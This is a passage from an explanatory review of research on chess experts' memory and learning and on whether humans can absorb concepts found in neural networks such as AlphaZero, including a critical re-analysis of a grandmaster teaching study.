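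Mirroring the positions reduced players' recall, which is good evidence that much of what experts know is tied to particular squares. If players stored only the relations between pieces, mirroring should have made no difference. Masters' recall fell the most in percentage points, but every group lost about a fifth of its usual recall, so masters' memory was not especially fragile. Masters also remembered mirrored positions better than the next-strongest group remembered normal ones.

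There are two reasons to interpret the result cautiously. First, a mirror image also reverses the direction of relations, so a bishop that attacked a piece to its right now attacks one to its left. Gobet and Simon regret that no transformation changes only the squares. Second, they accept that masters also have general knowledge, such as the concept of a fork (an attack on two pieces at once). General patterns may take longer to recognise than specific ones, in which case a five-second test would favour the specific ones.

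Even so, the experiment suggests that an expert can fail to recognise a familiar arrangement in an unusual place. For the same reason, some machine concepts may look alien to experts who already know the idea behind them.

### Patterns or constraints?

In 1998, Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang proposed a different explanation of expert memory, the constraint attunement hypothesis. A constraint is a relationship that matters to the goal of the task. Experts who pay attention to constraints can use them to work out what belongs where. The more constraints the material contains, the larger the experts' advantage can be, and they should have no advantage if it contains none.

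Vicente and Wang describe chess constraints at five levels: the board and pieces, how the pieces can move, tactics, strategy, and the purpose of the game. A master who notices that White is attacking on one wing can rule out many other plans. This narrows down the likely tactics, which narrow down where the pieces probably stand.

The hypothesis predicts when experts will have an advantage but does not describe the mental steps that produce it. Vicente and Wang saw it as a step toward a theory that would. Simon and Gobet (2000), in *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall*, reply that de Groot had the central idea in 1946 and that chunking theories already include it. They add that the hypothesis specifies no storage times or memory limits, so it cannot predict how recall depends on viewing time. They are defending their own theory, but this criticism seems right.

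The disagreement affects what we should expect from experts who meet alien concepts. If experts mainly use constraints, they should cope with an unfamiliar position as long as its tactics and strategy make sense, but that will not be enough if they mainly use stored patterns. The mirror experiment favours stored patterns, because mirroring preserves the tactics and strategy. A defender of constraint attunement could answer that the king's usual side of the board is also a constraint, though this would make the hypothesis harder to test.

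Ordinary random positions cannot decide between Vicente and Wang's hypothesis and template theory, because researchers usually make them by shuffling the pieces from a real game, which keeps the mix of pieces realistic. Masters might know, for example, that both sides usually still have a queen at that stage. Vicente and Wang therefore proposed choosing the pieces at random as well. Their hypothesis predicts that masters would then have no advantage, while template theory predicts a small one.

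Gobet and Waters ran this test with 36 players in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*. Their fully random positions broke even the most basic rules of chess, and only about one in 34 would be expected to have exactly one king of each colour. Players again saw each position for five seconds. The table gives the percentage of pieces they recalled.

| Players | Position from a game | Shuffled pieces | Fully random |
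|---|---|---|---|
| 7 grandmaster-level players | 83.7% | 18.3% | 14.8% |
| 12 masters and players just below | 61.3% | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| 10 moderate to strong club players | 55.1% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| 7 weaker club players | 40.1% | 12.3% | 12.0% |

Stronger players recalled fully random positions slightly better. After controlling for age and general visual memory, Gobet and Waters estimated that a grandmaster would recall about 1.25 more pieces than an average club player, a difference of 5.2 percentage points. CHREST had predicted 6.1 points.

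Strong players' advantage on fully random boards counts against the prediction that they would have none, but the effect is small. Skill explained only about 10% of the differences between players, and the grandmasters did slightly worse than the masters. As Vicente and Wang predicted, strong players had a larger advantage when positions had more structure. Template theory better explains the results on fully random boards, but the test doesn't show how much experts use constraints in positions that have them.

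Gobet and Waters also showed players positions in which only a third of the pieces were random. CHREST predicted that the grandmasters would recall 53% of the pieces, but they recalled only 28.1%. Randomising a third of the pieces reduced their usual recall by about two thirds.

Some players said they handled the strange positions by concentrating on a small part of the board. When the researchers limited CHREST to two rows, its results came closer to theirs. The players may have done this because the partly random positions were mixed in with much stranger ones, so the drop might be smaller in a different experiment. In this one, template theory overestimated how well the best players would use the familiar parts of a partly unfamiliar position.

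### Outside a player's own openings

Chess experts sometimes have to judge normal positions of a kind they seldom play. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tested expert players of similar general strength who specialised in different openings. The players recalled positions and solved problems from openings within and outside their specialism.

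On positions from their own openings, players performed about as well as players one standard deviation stronger. Gobet gives the standard deviation of Elo ratings as 200 points, so someone who performs like a 2500-rated grandmaster in familiar openings would perform roughly like a 2300-rated master in other openings. This conversion is rough, because the study measured recall and problem solving, not game results.

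The players also looked further ahead and considered fewer alternatives in their own openings than in other openings. This fits the idea that recognition narrows the search.

Bilalić and colleagues conclude that familiarity with a type of problem matters more than general strategies, and they doubt that teaching general strategies to future experts would work. The study supports the first claim better than the second, which would need a training experiment to test. Ratings can be misleading when choosing an expert to examine a machine's idea, because a grandmaster who doesn't play the relevant opening may judge the idea less well than a somewhat weaker player who specialises in that opening.

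### A chess network in Chess960

Neural networks can also depend on familiar positions. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that chooses moves without searching ahead. It plays standard chess at a rating of about 2750, but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960 (Fischer random chess), where the back-rank pieces start in a shuffled order.

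The researchers used simple classifiers, called probes, to look for six human concepts in the network's activity, much as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero. The concepts included control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight). The researchers trained the probes on standard chess positions, then tested them on 240 positions from Chess960 games. Players rated above 2200 had labelled these positions.

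With the most accurate type of probe, accuracy fell from 83.6% in standard chess to 72.4% in Chess960 for knight outposts, and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. Across all six concepts and three types of probe, the drop ranged from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points and averaged 7.6. The paper's summary describes a drop of 10–20%, which overstates these results.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks an abstract understanding of the concepts. Its poor play in Chess960 supports this, but probes trained on standard positions may have lost accuracy because they learned signals that work only there, and the network may represent the concepts differently in Chess960. Probes trained only on Chess960 positions often did even worse, but 240 positions may have been too few for them to learn from.

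The probes also became less accurate deeper in the network, falling from about 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. The researchers describe the deeper layers as increasingly alien, but these layers may store the human concepts in a form that the probes cannot detect.

Like the human players in the mirror experiment, the network did worse when pieces stood in unusual places, even though the general principles of chess still applied. The sizes of the two declines can't be compared, because one experiment measured how many pieces people remembered and the other measured how well a probe could detect a concept. But the study raises a practical problem for anyone who extracts concepts from a network, because a concept that the network uses reliably in standard positions might not carry over to unusual ones. A human who learned it as a general principle would then be learning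 something the network doesn't have.

### Remembering a position and judging an idea

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who saw a board for a few seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. An expert examining a machine's idea can keep the board in view and think for as long as necessary, so poor recall of an unfamiliar position does not mean the expert will judge it badly.

Gobet and Simon similarly argue, in discussing their mirror experiment, that an idea can be more general than the patterns that bring it to mind, because many different patterns can suggest the same general plan, such as an attack on the king. They say researchers would need other tasks to investigate this. In Holding and Reynolds's experiment, stronger players found better moves without having better recall, which supports the same distinction between ideas and patterns.

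Recall is related to playing strength but does not fully explain it. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (Gong, Ericsson and Moxley, 2015) found that higher-rated players tended to recall larger chunks. PsyPost's *pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* reports that among university students new to chess, accuracy in rebuilding real positions was the best predictor of playing strength, but it explained only 35% of the differences in strength.

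The study of opening specialists is the best evidence here that unfamiliarity also affects judgement, because players' problem solving suffered about as much as their recall. But the problems came from ordinary chess openings, which are much less strange than an alien concept might be. A more direct test would ask masters to choose moves in mirrored positions with plenty of time to think. The best move in a mirrored position is the mirror image of the best move in the original, so any drop in the quality of their moves would show how much their judgement depends on seeing the pieces in familiar places.

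## Which machine concepts can an expert learn?

Chunking theory and template theory suggest that experts learn a machine concept more easily when they already have more of it in memory. If the concept uses familiar patterns, the expert only has to connect them differently. If it uses unfamiliar patterns, the expert has to store those first. If there is no pattern, the expert can only store individual cases. Neither theory was designed to predict how people learn from machines, so the grading below is an inference from them, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

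### Five levels of difficulty

The easiest concepts to learn change how much a known pattern matters. For example, a player who already notices isolated pawns might learn that they are less of a weakness while the queens are still on the board. Adding to an existing chunk is quick in CHREST, so storing this correction should also be quick. The old judgement probably stays in memory, so the player needs some practice in choosing between it and the new one.

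Other concepts combine known patterns in a new way, so the player has to learn one new rule whose conditions are already familiar. AlphaZero's retreat with Qc1 may be an example, since strong players know its parts.

An invented example gives a rough idea of how many positions this takes. Suppose a master recognises 20 features in each position. Two of them make up the concept, and each of the other 18 appears in half of all positions. A learner with perfect memory who keeps only the features shared by every example has 18 irrelevant features left after one example, about 9 after two and about one after five. Real learners forget, and they need counterexamples to find out where the concept doesn't apply.

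A new recurring pattern takes longer to learn because the player has no existing chunk to look for. At CHREST's speeds, creating a chunk takes 8 seconds and each piece after the first adds 2, so a five-piece chunk takes about 16 seconds to store. But masters' chunks depend partly on exact squares, so a pattern that can appear in ten places might need ten chunks.

A template needs a stable core and several variants that show which details can change. Gobet and Jackson's training study gives a rough idea of how long a template takes to learn. They ran CHREST on the same 15 sessions as their two human learners, with 20 training positions in each. It learned 4,772 chunks and 107 templates in one run, and 5,811 chunks and 111 templates in the other. That is about 45 to 52 chunks per template, or six to seven minutes of learning at 8 seconds per chunk. An expert would need less time, since the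 program had not even learned the squares when it started.

The human learners' results suggest that a template's slots are harder to learn than its core. When a group of pieces they recalled matched one of CHREST's templates, most of the pieces belonged to the core. One learner usually placed no pieces that CHREST would have put in a slot, while about a quarter of the other learner's matching pieces were slot pieces.

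Finally, some results have no compact cue. An exhaustive search shows that a move wins, but nothing an expert can recognise distinguishes that position from similar ones where the move fails. The expert can memorise the answer, but it will not help with other positions.

| What the concept demands | What the expert must store | Examples needed (rough guess) |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting a known pattern | A corrected judgement attached to an existing chunk | A few |
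| Combining known patterns | One new rule with familiar conditions | About 5 to 20 |
| Learning a new recurring pattern | One or more new chunks, linked to a move or plan | Dozens |
| Building a new template | A core, its slots and the plans that go with them | Dozens to hundreds |
| No compact cue | The individual positions and their results | About as many as there are cases |

These guesses are probably too low, because CHREST's times cover only storing a pattern, not learning when to act on it. If the guesses are roughly right, the handful of puzzles per concept in the AlphaZero teaching study could teach a new combination but would be unlikely to teach a new template.

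### Queen against rook

Endgame tablebases allow a test of the hardest cases because they give learners as many examples as they want, always with the right answers. If experts still fail to learn from a tablebase, the cause can't be too few examples or wrong answers.

One of the first tablebases covered king and queen against king and rook. The computer scientist Ken Thompson built it for his chess machine, Belle. Chess players thought the queen won easily. According to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, top players at a tournament in New Jersey said so, then repeatedly failed to win against Belle's perfect defence.

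Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, used the tablebase to analyse 24 games in which masters and grandmasters had reached this ending. The queen's side won every game, but 32% of its moves delayed the win, by an average of 2.2 moves each. The rook's side made mistakes on 28% of its moves, and these hastened the loss by even more on average. The two sides' errors roughly cancelled out, which probably explains why the ending had looked easy. Against perfect defence, players with the queen who erred at this rate could expect to win within 50 moves only if the shortest win took about 14 moves or fewer.

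Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several-time US champion, accepted a challenge from Thompson to beat Belle with the queen. Jansen dates the match to 1977, though *MARK RUBERY CHESS* gives 1978. Browne started from one of the hardest positions, in which the shortest win took 31 moves. He had two hours and 50 moves, the usual limit before a game without captures or pawn moves is drawn, so he had 19 moves to spare.

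By move 33, Browne had wasted 20 moves. He prepared for a week and tried again from the same position, rotated on the board. This time he wasted 19 moves and won on move 50.

Jansen doubts that Browne made much progress in learning the ending in the week between the two games. Browne made 12 mistakes in each game, and the games ran a similar course until about move 31. In the second game, he then reached a manoeuvre that he could repeat, and it led straight to the win. Jansen suspects that Browne was slightly lucky to reach it.

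An International Master, the rank below grandmaster, used the same manoeuvre in one of Jansen's own experiments. The player studied the ending in books halfway through the experiments. Afterwards, the share of moves that were mistakes fell from 48% to 40%, and the average loss per move fell from 1.08 moves to 0.91, but neither change was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In the one game where the player used the manoeuvre, they made one mistake in 15 moves.

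This fits the grading fairly well. The manoeuvre is a recurring pattern that both players could recognise and reuse, while much of the rest of the ending seems to lack such patterns.

In one position from the experiments, the side with the rook had just moved its king to f6. The only reply that preserved the shortest win was a king move to f3, which gave no check and made no immediate threat. The International Master instead played a queen move that threatened to win at once. This made the win four moves longer. Jansen found that people with the queen often give check or make short-term threats, and seldom play waiting moves that leave the opponent with only harmful replies. Checks and threats are useful cues in most chess positions, but here they led to the wrong move.

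Players' ability to calculate also explains part of the results. Masters made far fewer mistakes once the win was less than about ten moves away, where they could often work it out. But they also made fewer mistakes in the positions furthest from a win. Jansen attributes this partly to the larger number of good moves in those positions and partly to simple rules that still worked, such as moving the king on the side with the queen away from the edge of the board. So a position's difficulty depends on both the length of the win and whether the position offers a reliable cue.

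More time to think may not solve the problem. Jansen checked the analysis in two endgame books, whose authors had worked without a clock. The analysis was mostly right for positions less than ten moves from a win, but in deeper positions each side's moves lost about half a move on average. Only two positions were much deeper, so the evidence is limited.

### Two bishops against a knight

Two bishops against a knight is a harder ending. Players long believed that the side with the knight could draw by reaching a certain defensive set-up, until Thompson's tablebase showed that the bishops win against it. The longest wins take 66 moves.

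Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, and his colleague Ivan Bratko used this ending to study how a human expert learns from a perfect source. Their expert was John Roycroft, a leading authority on endgame studies (composed endgame puzzles). Roycroft could consult the tablebase but did not master the ending.

Roycroft probably knew enough about chess, and the tablebase could supply any example he wanted, but it could not supply a reason that would carry over from one position to the next. One person's failure does not show that no such reason exists, and a result with no known compact cue may have one that nobody has found yet. The grandmaster John Nunn, who later analysed more than twenty endings from Thompson's tablebases in three books, expected that people would find more human-friendly explanations.

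### The human window

Michie used the term "human window" for the range of solutions that people can use. A solution can fall outside it by requiring too much memory or too much calculation. A tablebase needs almost no calculation because the answers are already stored, but nobody could memorise it. Even with four pieces, there are about 15 million ways to place them on the board, before removing illegal positions and mirror images. A search program's instructions may be short, but a person would take far too long to carry them out.

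A usable concept has to fall between these extremes, so it must be small enough to learn and quick enough to apply during a game. The five-level grading mostly measures the demand on memory, but a concept can also demand difficult calculation, as AlphaZero's move Qa1 does even though the idea behind it is easy.

Michie also proposed a way to test whether a machine's knowledge is usable. In 1988 he distinguished three standards for machine learning:

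- Weak machine learning improves a program's performance on new data.
- Strong machine learning also produces an explicit, symbolic statement of what the program has learned.
- Ultra-strong machine learning also teaches that knowledge to people, so that they perform better after studying it.

The third standard is close to the definition of absorbing a concept, since it requires people to perform better on new cases. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) also requires them to do better with the explanation than when learning on their own. Without that comparison, researchers could mistake improvement from practice for an effect of the explanation.

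*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits Stephen Muggleton and colleagues with the first experiment to meet Michie's standard. They gave people rules that a program had learned from examples, and the rules helped people classify new examples. The rules were in a logical language that translates almost directly into English, which is a large advantage over a direction in a neural network.

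### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

Muggleton's group then asked whether a correct explanation can make people worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, defined the effect of an explanation as follows:

E = C(explained) − C(alone)

C(explained) is people's accuracy on new cases after they study the machine's explanation, and C(alone) is their accuracy after learning from examples without it. The explanation is beneficial if E is above zero and harmful if E is below zero.

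Ai and colleagues disguised noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) so that people would not recognise it. In their Island Game, two players take turns claiming one of nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three that share a resource. These winning sets correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses.

A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules refer to pairs, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, a player should make two pairs while the opponent has none, because the opponent can block only one. To win in three, the player should make exactly one pair, so that the opponent's block leaves a position the player can win in two moves.

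The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online whose scores before training were neither very high nor very low. All of them practised on nine questions and saw the correct answers. Half also received the program's explanations in text and pictures. Everyone then chose moves in 15 positions that were rotated or flipped versions of those in the first test.

For wins in two moves, people who received explanations did better than those who learned alone (p = 0.028). For wins in one move, the explanations made no clear difference. For wins in three moves, people did worse after receiving them (p = 0.005), although the explanations were correct.

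Ai and colleagues explain this with a cognitive window, which has two limits much like those of Michie's human window. A rule should be simple enough to learn, and using it should take less mental effort than solving the problem directly. The explanation for one-move wins saved no effort, because anyone can look for a completed line. The explanation for three-move wins was too complex, so people probably learned only part of it.

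To measure complexity, the researchers counted how many different sets of rules a learner might have to consider:

size = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here n is the number of rules, m is the number of forms a rule can take, p is the number of basic concepts and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. In the Island Game, m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2. Two rules give 1,024 possibilities, four give about a million, and the seven rules needed for a three-move win give about 34 billion.

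The researchers estimated from people's written descriptions of their strategies that the online participants could handle about two rules and a group of university students about four. Nobody described the three-move strategy well.

The evidence for the exact limits is weak. Ai and colleagues estimated them from the same experiments they used to support the theory. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect, and the student comparison had only nine people. But the main result does show that a correct explanation can be harmful, so we can't assume that more explanation is always safe.

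The formula also suggests why experts might be able to learn more complex concepts than beginners. The rules were fairly short because people had already learned what a pair was; otherwise, each rule would have had to describe the arrangement of marks. A grandmaster's chunks could shorten an explanation in the same way, but only if the machine's concept can be described using them. Experts may therefore lose much of their advantage when the concept is alien.

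Large language models can now write explanations in ordinary English, but people do not necessarily learn from them. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* tested whether people could learn a strategy for choosing the most informative examples, either alone, with explanations from a language-model system, or with short explanations by human experts. It concluded that the model's explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* adds that such explanations can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion.

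### Passing a machine's strategy on

People can also learn by watching a machine and copying it, without any explanation. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a strategy learned this way would persist after the machine was gone.

The 1,155 participants played a game on networks of 12 nodes joined by links. Each player made ten moves, and each link added or subtracted points. Choosing the best immediate reward each time could earn at most 2,000 points. The better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400 each. Seven of those links, minus the losses, gave 2,650 points. Players saw only the links leading from their current node, so they could not see the large rewards in advance.

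The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other 15, the first generation had five humans and three machine players, which had learned the better strategy in a few minutes of training. From the second generation on, each participant chose one player from the previous generation to learn from. The participant watched that player's solutions to four networks, copied each solution and then tried the same network alone. The participant then solved four new networks, and those solutions became the demonstrations for the next generation.

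Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In every mixed population, people learned it from the machines, and it lasted until the final generation in 9 of the 15.

Across the four generations that learned from others, people in the mixed populations averaged about 309 points more than those in the human-only ones. The gap fell from about 405 points in the generation that could copy the machines directly to 229 in the last, so some of the benefit was lost as it passed between generations. In each generation, about 30 to 50% of people in the mixed populations described in writing the strategy of accepting losses. They also solved new networks, so many had learned a general idea rather than just copying a sequence of moves.

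The experiment shows that an idea can be very hard to discover but easy to learn. The strategy is at the easiest level of the grading above, because everyone already understood gains and losses and only had to judge early losses differently. In the researchers' pilot experiments, people could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, precise sequences of actions, which fits the harder levels.

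But learners did not have to understand the machine's strategy or judge whether it was good. Brinkmann and colleagues showed them the average scores of five players from the previous generation, and they used those scores to choose whom to copy. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. In the first generation of learners, 90% chose a machine.

In a computer simulation by the same team, when learners copied the highest scorer, machines helped the population keep strategies that humans would rarely discover. This benefit disappeared if learners copied someone at random. The result suggests that reliable scores mattered a lot, so an expert who examines a machine's idea without one is in a much harder position than the participants were.

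The task also unusually favoured a simple rule. The researchers had removed the roughly 9% of networks in which going for immediate rewards beat accepting losses, so learners never needed to recognise exceptions. A chess master who learns to sacrifice pieces or time for a later advantage has to know when the sacrifice will fail. The participants were not experts in the game and had no years of practice to unlearn.

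### Would a new word help?

People have no word for a machine concept that has no human counterpart. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose inventing one. They argue that humans and machines have different concepts, and that new words would let each refer to the other's. A good word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey precise information.

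In one demonstration, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One new word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. This is good evidence that a new word can help people direct a model, but much weaker evidence that people can learn an alien concept this way, since length and variety are already familiar ideas.

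The word might help a human expert by acting as a retrieval cue, which brings the concept to mind when it is needed. Template theory gives some reason for hope, because it links templates to the names of openings and the plans that go with them. Similarly, Rubery mentions a defensive set-up in queen against rook that Nunn calls the "third-rank defence". A player who knows the name can look up examples, discuss them and connect what they have in common.

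During a game, however, nobody tells the player which concept applies. The player has to recognise it from the position, and its name helps only if the position brings that name to mind. Experiments in which a speaking task did not disrupt masters' recall suggest that they recognise positions mainly by sight. An expert who learned a concept's name without its visual patterns could therefore talk about the concept without noticing when it applies.

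A new word is probably most useful during learning, when the expert can learn from it that several different-looking positions belong together. This would help most with new combinations of familiar patterns. If the positions share no compact cue, the word would help least because it would refer to a list of unrelated cases.

Researchers could test this by teaching the same machine concept to three groups of players, using identical positions. One group would learn an invented word for the concept, another would learn a familiar chess term that roughly fits, and the third would learn no word. The players would then choose moves in new positions without being told which concept applied. If the invented word works as a retrieval cue, the group that learned it should find more right moves than the group without a word. The familiar term might help too, but it could also lead players to apply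 the old idea where the machine's concept requires a different move.

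## What did four grandmasters learn from AlphaZero?

Schut and colleagues taught four grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero without naming them or explaining them in words. For each concept, they gave the grandmasters a few positions, showed them the lines AlphaZero preferred, and then tested whether they chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. All four scored higher after the lesson. How much this proves depends on how the researchers selected the concepts and what they counted as a correct answer.

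### Finding a direction in the network

AlphaZero searches many lines of play and chooses one. Schut and colleagues reasoned that if the chosen line follows a plan, something in the network's activations should distinguish it from the lines AlphaZero rated lower. For example, if the plan makes White's pieces more active, the chosen line should score higher at every step along a direction in the activations that corresponds to piece activity.

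They began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Under the Elo formula, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one. The disagreements should therefore involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training. To find each concept, the researchers set up this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃

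- v is the concept vector, with one weight for each number in a layer of the network.
- ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, which reflects the idea that a concept contains nothing irrelevant.
- z⁺(t) is the layer's activity after t moves of the chosen line.
- z⁻(t, j) is the layer's activity after t moves of a rejected line that leaves the chosen line at step j.
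- v · z is a score. To get it, multiply each weight by the matching number in the layer and add up the results.
- T is the length of the lines, and T̃ is the last step at which a rejected line can branch off. The researchers generally set T̃ to T − 5, so that every rejected line runs deep enough to compare.

As printed, the problem has a trivial solution, a vector of zeros. It satisfies all the constraints because it gives every line the same score, and no vector is smaller. A working version has to rule this out, for example by requiring the chosen line to score higher than the others by some margin.

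To see how the constraints work, suppose the layer has three numbers and the margin is 1. After one move, the chosen line differs from the rejected line by (0, 2, −3), and the smallest vector that separates them puts a weight of −1/3 on the third number. After two moves, the difference is (1, 2, 1). The first vector now fails because it relied on a temporary difference and gives the chosen line the lower score. The smallest vector that gives the chosen line a lead of 1 both times puts a weight of 1/2 on the second number.

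Some plans aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. The researchers reversed the inequality for these plans, since the chosen line should contain less of the concept. They also ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

The layers Schut and colleagues used contain 16,384 numbers each, while the lines from one position supply far fewer constraints, so some vector will nearly always fit. Finding one is therefore not evidence of a concept. They accept that many of their vectors represented known ideas or worked in only one position.

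A vector can also mix two concepts that tend to occur together. Schut (2025) shows this in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, using artificial images and a related method for finding concept vectors. When red shapes were more often triangles, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" became entangled, and redness appeared more important for recognising striped triangles. In the AlphaZero study, the researchers compared each chosen line with several rejected ones, partly to reduce this risk.

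They also looked for a single concept behind each plan, although a plan can have several. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) also compares chosen and rejected lines, but learns many features at once and separates the features the lines share from those that distinguish them. This method seems better suited to plans with several purposes, though the paper reports only initial checks of the separation.

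### Testing concepts on a weaker AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tested which vectors were useful by trying to teach them to another AI. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions where AlphaZero's chosen line scored higher on the vector than a rejected line at every step. They randomly split these into training and test sets.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. It had to be able to play chess without having learned the concept, so the researchers took the latest version that chose the same best move as the final AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on the training set, then measured how often the two ranked the same move first on a test set held out from training.

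To separate learning a concept from learning chess in general, the researchers gave other students random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students taught with prototypes improved faster on the concept. In the paper's examples, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

Students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than students taught with random positions did, so part of the benefit was general. The prototypes may simply have been unusually instructive positions, and the grandmasters could have benefited from them in the same way.

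The test compared the networks' first choices, without search. AlphaZero plays about 1,000 Elo points weaker that way, according to *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023). This filter favours ideas a network can recognise without calculating, which probably helps human learners too. But the grandmasters later had to match the move AlphaZero chose after searching, and some of those moves depend on long calculations.

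The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

### Testing for novelty

A useful concept might already be familiar to every grandmaster, so Schut and colleagues looked for new ones by running positions from grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network. In layer 19, the human games produced activity in 7,857 independent directions and AlphaZero's games in 8,269, about 5% more. In layer 23, which helps choose the move, the figures were 6,544 and 6,771. The researchers took this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human games, and searched for concepts in these two layers.

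They then scored each concept vector:

novelty = error when rebuilding v from k human directions − error when rebuilding v from k AlphaZero directions

Each set of k directions comes from one group of games. A positive score means the directions from AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter.

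Of every 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass the first filter, and about 175 of those would also pass the second. The grandmasters therefore saw concepts drawn from fewer than 2% of the candidates, so their results are weak evidence of how well humans could learn a typical direction in AlphaZero's network.

The novelty score is a reasonable way to find ideas that are rare in human games, but weaker evidence that humans don't know them. A grandmaster may understand an idea and avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which may have biased the comparison towards AlphaZero's directions, though some concepts still failed.

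Schut and colleagues acknowledge that people could disagree about whether a concept is new, because the only new part may be when to use a familiar idea, such as a sacrifice. In the five-level grading of difficulty, such a concept would be a new combination of known patterns.

### The lesson

In the 2023 version of their paper, Schut and colleagues identify the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four had held world championship titles of some kind. The published scores and comments are anonymous.

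The experiment had three phases:

1. Each grandmaster chose moves in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, without help.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's solutions.
3. The grandmaster chose moves in new puzzles on the same concepts.

The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. The grandmasters worked at home, with two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. Someone with 12 puzzles had about ten minutes to solve each one and five minutes to study each solution. AlphaZero's solution contained a main line and, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, a few relevant variations.

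The puzzles had no labels, so the grandmasters had to work out which ones belonged together. This made the lesson harder than four examples per concept might suggest. A grandmaster who failed to group the puzzles could still have noticed what AlphaZero's moves had in common overall.

The researchers did not count a move that matched AlphaZero's as correct if the grandmaster had chosen it for the wrong reason. This rule reduces the effect of lucky guesses, but it also makes the scores depend partly on how the researchers judged the grandmasters' written reasoning.

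| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The last entry may be a misprint, because the published improvement for the fourth grandmaster is 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 but not 7 of 15.

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). The first grandmaster accounted for 5 of the 11 additional correct answers. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

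### How strong is the statistical evidence?

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average matches their counts (11/13 = 0.85), but the standard error is too small to fit them.

The change on each concept is a whole number of puzzles. The 13 changes have to add up to 11, with eight above zero, three at zero and two below. The most even set that fits has five gains of 2, three gains of 1, three zeros and two losses of 1. The squares of these changes add up to 25, so the standard error is

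√((25 − 11²/13) / 12) / √13 ≈ 0.32

Any other set that fits the counts gives a larger standard error. The published 0.12 might be the square of the standard error, which would then be about 0.35, but this is only a guess.

The correction makes the evidence much weaker. The average gain is seven standard errors above zero with the published standard error, but only 2.7 with the smallest standard error consistent with the counts (p ≈ 0.02). A sign test, which compares the number of gains (8) with the number of losses (2) and ignores their size, gives p = 0.11. Both calculations treat the concepts as independent, although each grandmaster contributed three or four of them. If each grandmaster were equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in 16.

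So there is moderate evidence that scores rose overall. The evidence that most of the concepts were learnable is weaker, because four puzzles per phase are too few to judge a single concept. If no one had learned anything, and a grandmaster had a 36% chance of solving any puzzle (the average over both phases), scores would still have risen by luck on about 4.6 of the 13 concepts and fallen on as many. Scores actually rose on 8 concepts and fell on 2, which is better than that, but some of the 8 rises were probably luck.

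Schut and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and call for a larger study, which seems right.

### Provoking a weakness

One concept that a grandmaster appeared to learn involves moving a bishop to a square in two moves instead of one. White can develop the bishop directly to e3, a natural square near the centre, and the grandmaster chose this move. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3.

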